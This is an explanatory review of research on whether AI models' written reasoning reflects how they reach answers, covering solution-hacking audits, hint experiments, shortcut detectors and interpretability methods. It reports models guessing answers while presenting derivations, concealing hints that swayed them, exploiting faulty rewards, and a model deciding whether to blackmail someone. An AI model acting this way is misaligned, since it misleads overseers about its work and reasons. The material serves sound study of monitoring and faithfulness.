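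The reversal in Claude Opus 4.8 appears only among wrong answers. In the main set, flagged solutions with wrong answers rose from about 12% of all solutions in version 4.7 to about 30% in version 4.8, while flagged solutions with right answers fell slightly, from 8.9% to 8.0%. The newer version guessed more and failed more, but hacked answers added no more to its score than they had to version 4.7's.

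### Whether the true rates are higher

On the experts' sample, the panel missed 40 of 103 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. These counts cover 293 of the 300 solutions. Because the misses outnumber the false alarms, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* calls all its rates lower bounds.

That conclusion depends on how common hacks are. Suppose the panel always catches 61% of hacks and wrongly flags 17% of clean solutions. If 400 of 1,000 solutions are hacks, it catches about 245 and wrongly flags about 101, so it reports 346, which is too few. If only 100 are hacks, it catches 61 and wrongly flags about 152, so it reports 213, more than twice the true number. In general, if the true share of hacks is p, the panel flags a share of

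0.61p + 0.17(1 − p).

At these error rates, the panel's measured rate would be correct if about 30% of solutions were hacks, too high if fewer were, and too low if more were. The measured 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam would correspond to a true rate of about 46%, and the measured 28.3% on competition problems would correspond to about 26%.

However, the false-alarm rate cannot be 17% everywhere. The panel flagged 13 of the 603 solutions to easy problems, so it wrongly flagged at most about 2% of them. Solutions to easy problems are easier to judge, so the rate could be higher on hard problems. But even on the hard problems, the panel flagged only 12.3% of Kimi K3's solutions and 14.1% of Gemini's, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 17% of each model's clean solutions.

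The way the researchers chose the sample may explain the high figure. Before the panel existed, they used a single model as the judge, and they deliberately picked 107 solutions that it had flagged and 193 that it had not, so flagged solutions were more common in the sample than in the main set. Many of the clean solutions were in the sample because the single judge had wrongly flagged them, and the panel was probably more likely than usual to flag them wrongly too. The hacks in the sample were likewise easier than usual to catch.

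A second calculation corrects for the single judge's errors. The experts confirmed 62.6% of its flags and found hacks in 20.7% of the solutions it had passed. If the judge flags 200 of 1,000 solutions, about 125 of those are hacks, and so are about 166 of the other 800, which makes the true rate 29% rather than 20%. The researchers applied this correction separately to each model and subject in the three-model sample. The estimated hack rate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

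This is good evidence that the single judge undercounted hacks by those three models on hard problems, but it does not extend to every rate in the study. With the same pooled figures, the correction lowers any flag rate above about 36%, so GPT-4.1's rate would fall from 60.4% to about 46%. On easy problems, it would imply that a fifth of the solutions that passed were hacks, which is hard to believe when models got 89.1% of the answers right. The researchers also do not report how often the panel errs on solutions with right answers, so the range from 8.2% to 44.1% could be too high or too low.

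### An instruction that forbids shortcuts

The researchers next told the three panel models not to take shortcuts and let them say they could not solve the problem rigorously. They tried four versions of the instruction. One listed forbidden strategies, one required proof that the answer was unique, and one explained the marking but allowed exhaustive search where no analytic method exists. The strictest made the model name its method in advance, then label each key step as derived or guessed. The table gives the results for 1,008 solutions to hard problems.

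| Instruction | Right (%) | Right and not flagged (%) | All flagged (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| List of forbidden strategies | 38.3 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Proof that the answer is the only one | 37.6 | 34.1 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Marking rule, search allowed | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Method named in advance | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

The share of correct, unflagged answers barely changed under the first three instructions. The researchers argue that if the models had been able to derive the hacked answers, this share should have risen once the shortcut was forbidden. That seems a fair reading for the hardest problems. But on competition mathematics the share rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under one instruction, so the models could apparently derive some of the answers they had been guessing.

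The strictest instruction reduced right answers by 8.2 points, including 3.4 points from solutions that the panel would have accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 lost the most, with its share of right, unflagged answers falling from 41.2% to 33.0%. A model that declines to answer may also have had a sound derivation but too little confidence in it. Fewer flags may not mean fewer shortcuts, because the judges see only what a model writes, and a model could search for an answer and then present it as a derivation.

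The researchers suggest that outcome rewards encourage models to hack, since a model may earn the reward by guessing but cannot earn it by saying it could not solve the problem. They did not test this explanation.

### When a search proves the answer

One of the paper's main examples of a hack does not fit the paper's definition of one. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model calculated that the sixth root of N is about 200,162.3, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sets of candidates until one gave N.

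According to the researchers, this shows only that the candidate "matches the given product", but the problem requires nothing more. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so if six primes multiply to N, no other primes can. The thallium solution, by contrast, left other salts possible. *Transformation*, a column in Quanta Magazine, even uses multiplying prime factors as an example of an easy way to check an answer.

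The search does not rely on a spurious correlation either. The sixth root of a product of six different numbers always lies between the smallest and the largest of them, so searching near it works for any problem of this kind, whereas a shortcut would fail if the numbers changed. The only fault left is that the model did not use the "intended number-theoretic derivation", which the researchers do not describe. Their opening example, in which a model solves a quadratic equation by trying values, has the same weakness. A quadratic has at most two roots, so a model that finds two exact roots by trial has found them all.

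This objection applies to a minority of the flagged solutions. Numerical search and enumeration account for about 16% of them in mathematics and less than 6% in physics and chemistry. Guessed formulas are the largest group in mathematics (44.0%) and physics (65.5%), and guessed answers are the largest in chemistry (60.1%). These proportions are approximate, because the single judge and an expert chose the same category for fewer than half of 67 solutions that both called hacks.

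A guessed formula leaves the answer unsupported, but it is not necessarily a shortcut in the sense used here. One model, asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length, got stuck and gave the correct answer, a parabola, from memory. Testing whether it relied on the wording of a familiar question would require changing the rope's properties and checking whether it still answered "parabola". An audit covers the solution to only one version of a problem, so it can show that a derivation is missing but not what the model would do if the problem changed.

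### Computer-checked proofs

Much of the doubt in these audits comes from the judges. In mathematics, a program can do part of their job. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step against fixed rules, so a proof fails the check if it relies on a formula asserted without proof or a pattern inferred from three cases.

A model may have recalled a derivation even if it passes a check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. But Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so Claude could follow a known argument. Solving a problem with no known solution gives stronger evidence of reasoning.

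On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written, Lean-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This means that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers in a number of operations that grows only as a power of n, although such methods exist for the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column (ad + bc for a table with rows a, b and c, d), and the determinant is the same sum with some signs reversed (ad − bc).

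Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979, so a model could have given the right answer by repeating the conjecture, but there was no proof to repeat. The models did draw on known techniques. Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalisation. Scott Aaronson calls this method "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But a mathematician who combined old techniques into the first proof of a conjecture would get credit for reasoning, and it is hard to see why a model should be held to a different standard.

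Aaronson considers the Lean versions a much stronger guarantee of correctness than journals normally demand. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they care about. As the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 points out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Lean does not check whether a definition has changed or a condition is missing. Such a change is the formal counterpart of a hack that the audits found most often in physics, where a model drops a condition without saying so and solves an easier problem. The change is much easier to check for in Lean, because a reader needs to examine only the definitions and the final statement, not the 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof.

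A proof can also be certain but hard to understand. In October 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the written version so confusing that she compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics. She and several colleagues then spent weeks working out how the proof worked. Other proofs may never get that attention, such as the one for the Riemann hypothesis, which *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

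A Lean file does not record how a model found the proof. When Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, Anthropic published a formal proof and separately described how the model had approached the problem, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The formal proof could have been identical whether Claude followed one plan from the start or tried thousands and kept the one that worked. Neither route would count as solution hacking, because the proof establishes the result and nobody intended the model to use a particular method.

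## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Audits check whether the written steps are valid, but not whether the answer depends on them. To test that, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose a model is asked for the cost of seven $12 tickets with $10 off the total. It writes that 7 × 12 is 84 and that 84 − 10 is 74, then answers 74. Both steps are valid. To test whether the answer depends on them, an experimenter changes the first result to 94 and lets the model continue from there. If the model answers 84, it used the written result. If it still answers 74, the number came from somewhere else, such as a hint, memory or a fresh multiplication. An answer can also depend on a wrong step, as it would if another model wrote that 7 × 12 is 82 and subtracted 10 from that to answer 72.

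### Changing a step or cutting the reasoning short

Experimenters can alter a written step, replace all the steps with unrelated text, or cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. They can also leave the steps alone and add or remove a hint in the question.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B on school mathematics, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and a collection of harder reasoning tasks.

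| Question set | Original accuracy (%) | Followed the changed step to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

Jia and Mu conclude that written steps contribute little to the answer on problems the model finds easy and contribute more on hard ones. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of change were the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts category.

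The three rows are not quite comparable, because the changes to GSM8K altered numbers or operators, while the others inserted false claims such as "the answer is clearly B". Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. False claims misled the model in 6.5% of GSM8K cases, and altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on the arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the difficulty of the task and 0.8% to the kind of change. This seems to understate the effect of the kind of change, because false claims misled the model at most 24.2% of the time on the same arithmetic task, about 40 points less often than altered numbers did.

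The 40.9% figure for the hardest set may also be too high. Human annotators checked a sample of cases counted as following the error and judged that the model had ignored the changed step in 40% of them. If that held for all such cases, the figure would fall to about 25%, close to the one for MMLU.

A model that ignores a wrong step may still have needed the correct one. Its input still includes the question and the earlier steps, so a careful solver should notice an error such as 7 × 12 = 94. The model also writes new steps after the error, and its answer may depend on those.

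Steps written by an experimenter can also have too little effect because a model may ignore text that doesn't read like its own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or pointing out other options into a model's reasoning as it decided whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or copied from another context barely changed the decisions. The effects were much larger when the researchers instead resampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the same meaning, and some types of sentence stopped the blackmail altogether.

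Cutting the reasoning short tests its effect without inserting any text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They kept only problems on which the reasoning clearly helped. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and this jump was a median of 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

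The researchers then altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its original answer 61% of the time when the altered numbers came before the jump, and 95% of the time when they came after it. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. But much of that text is checking, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. An unchanged answer therefore does not show what would have happened if there had been a mistake.

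### Hints that the model does not mention

The best-known hint experiments come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training with outcome rewards raised the rates a little before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit a flaw in the reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

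Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young attributed that answer to a Stanford professor in one type of hint, to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation in another, and to unauthorised access to the answer key in a third. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was highest for the hint about a stolen answer key (79.4%) and lowest for the hint about a supposed earlier choice (35.5%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic team's figure for it, but this does not show that the model had become more likely to acknowledge hints, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of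 acknowledgments, and the developers may have updated the model.

The measured rate depends heavily on how the chains of thought are judged. Young also tried a procedure that searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of language models. With this procedure, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A chain of thought can include a mention of a professor but no statement that the professor's opinion determined the answer, so a search for key phrases will tend to give a higher figure.

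By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so readers who see only the final answer learn much less about the hint's role. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which examines this gap in more detail, reports that the models acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases. Brevity may explain some of the gap, since a final answer often leaves out most of the reasoning.

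Newer models have the same weakness when the cue is less obvious. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models for opinions on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or through a tool that the model appeared to have called.

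Gema and colleagues took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the views from raw material, and also when the evidence came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Gema and colleagues note that this measures what a model reports, not whether its written reasoning produced the answer.

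*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the usual faithfulness score as the share of hint-influenced answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint. It proves that a wrapper around a model can score a perfect 1 if it can reliably tell whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. The wrapper removes every unacknowledged hint and asks again, so those cases drop out of the count. This may well make the whole system more trustworthy, but it does not make the model itself any more open about its reasons.

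### Effects that pass through the steps

The hint can change the answer through the chain of thought even if the chain of thought never mentions it. For instance, the chain of thought might include only facts that favour the professor's choice and then draw the conclusion they support. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such reasoning is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

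They separate two routes with mediation analysis. Let x be the question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with a hint, c_h the reasoning written for that, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the prompt contains no hint and the reasoning was written without one. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 percentage points. Leaving the hint out but supplying reasoning written with the hint present raises it from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points. In this example, more of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

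With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three of the smaller models they tested, on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint gave away the answer in a data tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option, a pattern the model had to pick up from examples. The judge that decided whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the mentions, but the conclusions of their other tests held under a stricter check that excluded any text containing the hint's words.

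They also sampled each model many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. Even the higher figure is limited reassurance, because a person usually reads only one attempt, which may not be one that mentions the hint.

Macar and colleagues traced the indirect route sentence by sentence. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion had swayed a model and, for each, one chain of thought that did not mention the suggestion. They then gave the model the same question without the suggestion, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The share of answers matching the suggestion usually rose gradually as they added sentences. Reasoning written with the suggestion in the prompt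 also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model was less likely to reconsider.

The answers in these cases depend on the written steps, but the steps themselves depend on a spurious cue.

### Four variables and four possible structures

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of dependence at once. They distinguished the instruction (Z), the thinking (T), the reasoning steps (X) and the answer (Y). Reasoning models first write the thinking, which is long and exploratory, and then the steps, which are a tidier solution. Ordinary models have no separate thinking stage.

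To test whether the steps affect the answer, the researchers keep the instruction and thinking fixed and replace the steps with random ones. They test the thinking the same way. To test the instruction, they keep the model's text fixed and add "I think the answer is w" to the question, where w is wrong. They measure each effect as the share of the original accuracy that the change removes. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on three-digit multiplication fell from 99.0% to 65.2% with random steps, so the effect is (99.0 − 65.2) / 99.0, or 34.1%.

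Fu and colleagues then use McNemar's test to determine whether a link exists. Among the questions whose result changed, they check whether more went from right to wrong than chance would explain. They treat a significant effect of either the thinking or the steps as a link from reasoning to answer, which leaves four possible structures.

| Structure | Does the wrong suggestion affect the answer? | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Fu and colleagues' interpretation |
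|---|---|---|---|
| I. Causal chain | No | Yes | Reasoning (the ideal) |
| II. Common cause | Yes | No | Explaining an answer already chosen |
| III. Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| IV. Isolation | No | No | Recalling a memorised answer |

Each model attempted six sets of problems in mathematics and logic. The ideal structure appeared in five of the six sets for DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B, whose developers trained it mainly by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. It appeared in three sets for each of three distilled models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. For the five ordinary models, it appeared in an average of 30% of the sets. The fairest comparison is between three models of the same size and family. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its distilled relative each had the ideal structure in three sets, and QwQ-32B had it in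 five.

These categories make the differences look sharper than they are. With random steps, GPT-4 lost 7.1% of its accuracy on one logic set. This drop was not significant on 204 questions, so Fu and colleagues classify GPT-4 as recalling memorised answers. DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.3% on another logic set, which was significant on 600 questions, so they classify it as having the ideal structure. The two drops are nearly the same size. DeepSeek-R1 may have kept over 90% of its accuracy because its thinking was intact and already contained the answer. If either the thinking or the steps would be enough to produce the answer, replacing only one at a time can make both look unimportant.

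The instruction test also covers only one cue, a suggestion from the user. A model could guess from the number of rules in a logic problem, as BERT did, write that guess into its steps, and still have the ideal structure.

Fu and colleagues next trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with an outcome reward on mathematics problems. The number of ideal structures rose from one to four out of six. They describe this as reducing spurious correlations and strengthening causal links, but their averages support only the reduction in spurious correlations. The average effect of the wrong suggestion fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, but the average effect of the steps also fell, from 61.2% to 58.7%. On addition, the suggestion's effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

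A separate test gives better evidence. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to competition problems, much like the small kiwis in GSM-Symbolic. With these additions, the model lost 39% of its accuracy before training and about 17% afterwards. The researchers also trained another small model on the same data, once by distillation and once by reinforcement learning. Distillation gave higher accuracy on ordinary problems, but reinforcement learning did better on the problems with irrelevant numbers.

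### When an outcome reward teaches a shortcut

These results do not necessarily contradict the theory that answer-only rewards favour shortcuts, because that theory assumes a cue that predicts the reward about as well as real reasoning does. Fu and colleagues trained on ordinary mathematics problems, which presumably did not come with a user's suggestion that was always right, so a habit of following suggestions would have earned no reward. Using every number in a problem would also have earned no reward when some of the numbers were irrelevant.

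Zhang and colleagues, in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested the opposite case with the same small model and the same algorithm, GRPO. They gave the correct answer to each mathematics problem as its question number. The model's reward rose far above that of one trained without this cue, but its performance collapsed when the researchers removed the cue or made it misleading. The cue was always right in training, the condition the theory requires, and the problems were hard, so copying the answer was much easier than solving them.

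The two studies' results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the training problems contain a usable shortcut. This explanation is an inference, because the studies used different problems and different tests. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same problems, each with a cue that is right 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and then test them without the cue.

### Early commitment to an answer

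Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to detect shortcuts while a model is reasoning. They propose that a model will be confident early if it already has its answer from a cue, but will become confident gradually if it is working the answer out.

They created shortcuts in three ways. In the stated-hint setting, the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, which is correct. The hidden-hint setting uses the disguised question numbers for mathematics problems and, for programming questions, puts the solution at the start of the prompt without explanation. In the biased-scoring setting, the questions are normal but the training reward is faulty, because it counts any multiple of 5 as correct for a mathematics problem and any answer containing a "2" as correct for a programming question.

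After each reasoning step, the researchers insert a marker that makes the model begin its final answer. They then read the probabilities p_i that it gives to every possible next token and calculate

confidence = Σ p_i log p_i.

Confidence is the entropy of the distribution with its sign reversed. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, so confidence is higher. The final score is the area under the confidence curve over the whole chain of thought, which is high when the model becomes confident early.

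The method does not require the correct answer. But it uses only the next token, which may be only the first part of a long answer, so it is probably less reliable for code.

Zhang and colleagues report its success as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful response. Suppose two shortcuts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three faithful responses score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The shortcut scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The next table compares the entropy score with a slower method, which samples eight answers after each step and measures how often they agree.

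| Setting | Mathematics, entropy | Mathematics, eight samples | Code, entropy | Code, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated hint | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| Hidden hint | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.774 | 0.716 |
| Biased scoring | 0.904 | 0.941 | 0.773 | 0.743 |

(A later comparison in the same paper gives 0.928 rather than 0.904 for biased scoring in mathematics.)

A third method, which tracks the probability of the correct answer, scored 0.947 on hidden hints in mathematics but 0.100 on biased scoring. The second score is far below 0.5, which means the method ranked the responses backwards. This happened because the biased reward had drawn the model away from the correct answer.

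The number of false alarms depends on how common shortcuts are, although AUROC does not. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.88 might catch 80% of shortcuts and wrongly flag 20% of faithful responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses were shortcuts, it would flag 40 of them along with 190 faithful ones.

The entropy score also did better than GPT-4o, which judged the written reasoning directly. That comparison is uneven, because GPT-4o's prompt contained the response but not the question.

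### What the hint-removal label measures

All these scores depend on which responses Zhang and colleagues call shortcuts. With a stated or hidden hint, they count a right answer as a shortcut if removing the hint makes it wrong, and as faithful if it stays right. This shows whether the model needed the hint, but a model may also use a hint it doesn't need.

| Can the model solve the problem alone? | Did it take the answer from the hint? | Label |
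|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Faithful |
| Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| No | Yes | Shortcut |

The label in the second row can be wrong, because a model that can add may still copy the total from a worksheet, and the label would count this as faithful reasoning. Chance can cause the opposite error. If a model ignores the hint and solves a certain problem half the time, with independent attempts, it will be right with the hint and wrong without it a quarter of the time, and in those cases it will be wrongly labeled as using a shortcut.

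The shortcut label reveals little about a particular derivation, as one published example shows. A class has 93 pupils, of whom 70 take mathematics and 54 take a language, and everyone takes at least one. With the hidden hint, the model correctly calculated that 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 pupils take both, so 70 − 31 = 39 take only mathematics. Without the hint, it derived 39 again but then changed its answer to 28, citing "typical problem constraints and options". Training had evidently left the model with a habit of looking for cues, which is a fault. But the first derivation gets the shortcut label even though its steps are enough to establish the answer.

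The example for stated hints looks more like a shortcut. The model's equations led to a contradiction, and it wrote that 17/6 is approximately 3/7 before giving the answer 60. However, the response printed as its attempt without the hint is about a different problem, the area of some rugs, so the example cannot show that the hint changed the model's answer.

When the scoring is biased, the researchers mark the same answer again with a correct checker, and call it a shortcut if only the faulty checker accepted it. This test doesn't require removing a hint. In their example, the model found two contributions to a total, 1 and 15, and then answered 15 instead of 16. This is probably a shortcut, since the faulty checker accepts multiples of 5. However, an accidental mistake ending in 0 or 5 would get the same label.

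A model may also be confident early simply because the problem is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how early they could predict a model's answer from its internal activity with how early another language model could predict it from the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in how the two kinds of prediction improved as the reasoning went on was 0.417 on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. On the easier questions, the answer was usually available almost from the start. Larger models also settled on MMLU answers earlier than smaller ones, presumably because they knew more of them.

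None of these questions contained a planted hint, so an early answer does not by itself indicate a shortcut. A fixed threshold would also affect models unequally, because Gemma 4 settles on an answer much earlier than gpt-oss-20b does.

Easy problems are mostly labeled faithful, because the model can solve them without help, but they also produce early confidence. The same is true of problems where the model copied an answer it could have worked out itself. Both count as false alarms, although in the second case the detector has correctly flagged a copied answer that was mislabeled. The method could therefore be better at finding copied answers than its AUROC suggests, or it could partly be detecting something else about the problems.

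Hints that point to a wrong answer can help show when a model is copying. If the model repeatedly gives the right answer without the hint and the hinted wrong answer with it, it followed the hint on a problem it could solve. Young's experiments used only wrong hints. Applying the entropy score to cases where the answer changes in this way would show whether early confidence can distinguish copying from knowing the answer.

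## Evidence from inside the network

A chain of thought leaves out any reasoning a model does without writing it down, and the amount of this hidden reasoning may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. To find out how such a model reached an answer, researchers have to study its internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. This kind of study is called interpretability.

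Internal evidence would matter even if models wrote everything down, because two networks can give the same answers on every test by different computations. Suppose the questions all add three single digits, such as 2 + 3 + 4. One network might add the first two numbers and then the third, another might add the last two and then the first, and a third might have stored all 1,000 answers in a table. All three would answer every question correctly. A question with larger numbers would expose the table, but no question could distinguish the two networks that add. Looking inside a commercial language model might reveal a table before anyone outside the company finds a question the model fails.

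### What a probe can find

A researcher can train a probe to predict the sum of the first two numbers in a question, a + b, from a network's activity. The researcher runs the network on a few thousand questions, records one layer's activity for each as a list of numbers, and fits weights that predict a + b from the list. If the weights also predict a + b accurately on questions left out of the fitting, the layer contains enough information to work out a + b.

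A probe can predict a quantity from a network's activity even if the network has not computed that quantity. Suppose one neuron's activity equals a and another's equals b. A probe that gives both neurons a weight of 1 will predict a + b perfectly, but the probe has done the addition. A more complex probe can do more of the computation itself.

A network may also hold information that it never uses. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes two networks that behave identically on all inputs, although one has an extra neuron that plays no causal role. A probe could read that neuron as easily as any other. So although Chen and colleagues' probes detected the operation behind a redefined symbol, this alone does not show that the models used that information in their calculations.

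Probes can also find patterns by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers can easily make the same mistake when they probe a network with thousands of neurons.

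In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. An untrained copy of the network is a useful comparison, because a method that finds the same "reasoning" there has not found anything the network learned.

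### Swapping internal states

Interventions on a network's internal activity can show whether it uses a piece of information. Geiger and colleagues developed the main framework for these interventions and present it in full in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches each of its intermediate variables to part of the network's activity. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing each matched part affects the network's answer in the same way as changing the corresponding variable affects the algorithm's.

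The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal state from a run on one question into a run on another. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network computes a + b and then adds c. The researcher runs it on 5 + 1 + 7 and saves the state that should represent a + b, which is 6. The researcher then runs it on 2 + 3 + 4, where a + b is 5, and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the network will add 4 to 6 and answer 10.

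An answer of 9, the normal total for 2 + 3 + 4, would mean the swap had no effect. An answer of 13, the total for 5 + 1 + 7, would mean the state determined the whole answer. Either result counts against the hypothesis for that part of the network, though another part might still represent a + b.

The network would also answer 10 if the state represented b + c, because the swap would bring in 1 + 7 = 8 and the network would add this to 2. Swapping in a state from 5 + 1 + 8 distinguishes between the two possibilities.

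| What the swapped state represents | Answer with a state from 5 + 1 + 7 | Answer with a state from 5 + 1 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 10 | 10 |
| b + c | 10 | 11 |
| a | 12 | 12 |
| b | 7 | 7 |
| c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 13 | 14 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at 100% the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and that a lower score shows how good an approximation it is. Researchers need to compare the score with a baseline, because on yes-or-no questions the network's answer can match the prediction about half the time even when the swap has no effect.

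### When the mapping does the work

A network may spread a + b across several neurons, so researchers now look for combinations of neurons. They apply a reversible mapping to a layer's activity, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the mapping to turn the numbers back into neuron activity. They usually train the mapping to make the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

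Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that almost any network can match any algorithm for its task if the mapping between the network and the algorithm can be arbitrarily complex. The proof assumes that every input produces a different state in each layer, and that each layer has a state leading to each possible answer. It also assumes that there are countably many inputs, that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's variables, and that the network does the task correctly.

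Roughly, if every question has its own internal state, a complex enough mapping can identify the question from the state, compute a + b, and place the sum where it should be under the hypothesis. After a swap, the reverse mapping can produce a state that makes the network answer 10. Because the mapping does all the arithmetic, the match is not evidence of how the network adds.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. One of their tasks uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name accordingly. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible mapping, they could align the algorithm even with the two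 smallest models, which never learned the task. Before training, when the parameters were still random, the IIA was 100% at every size.

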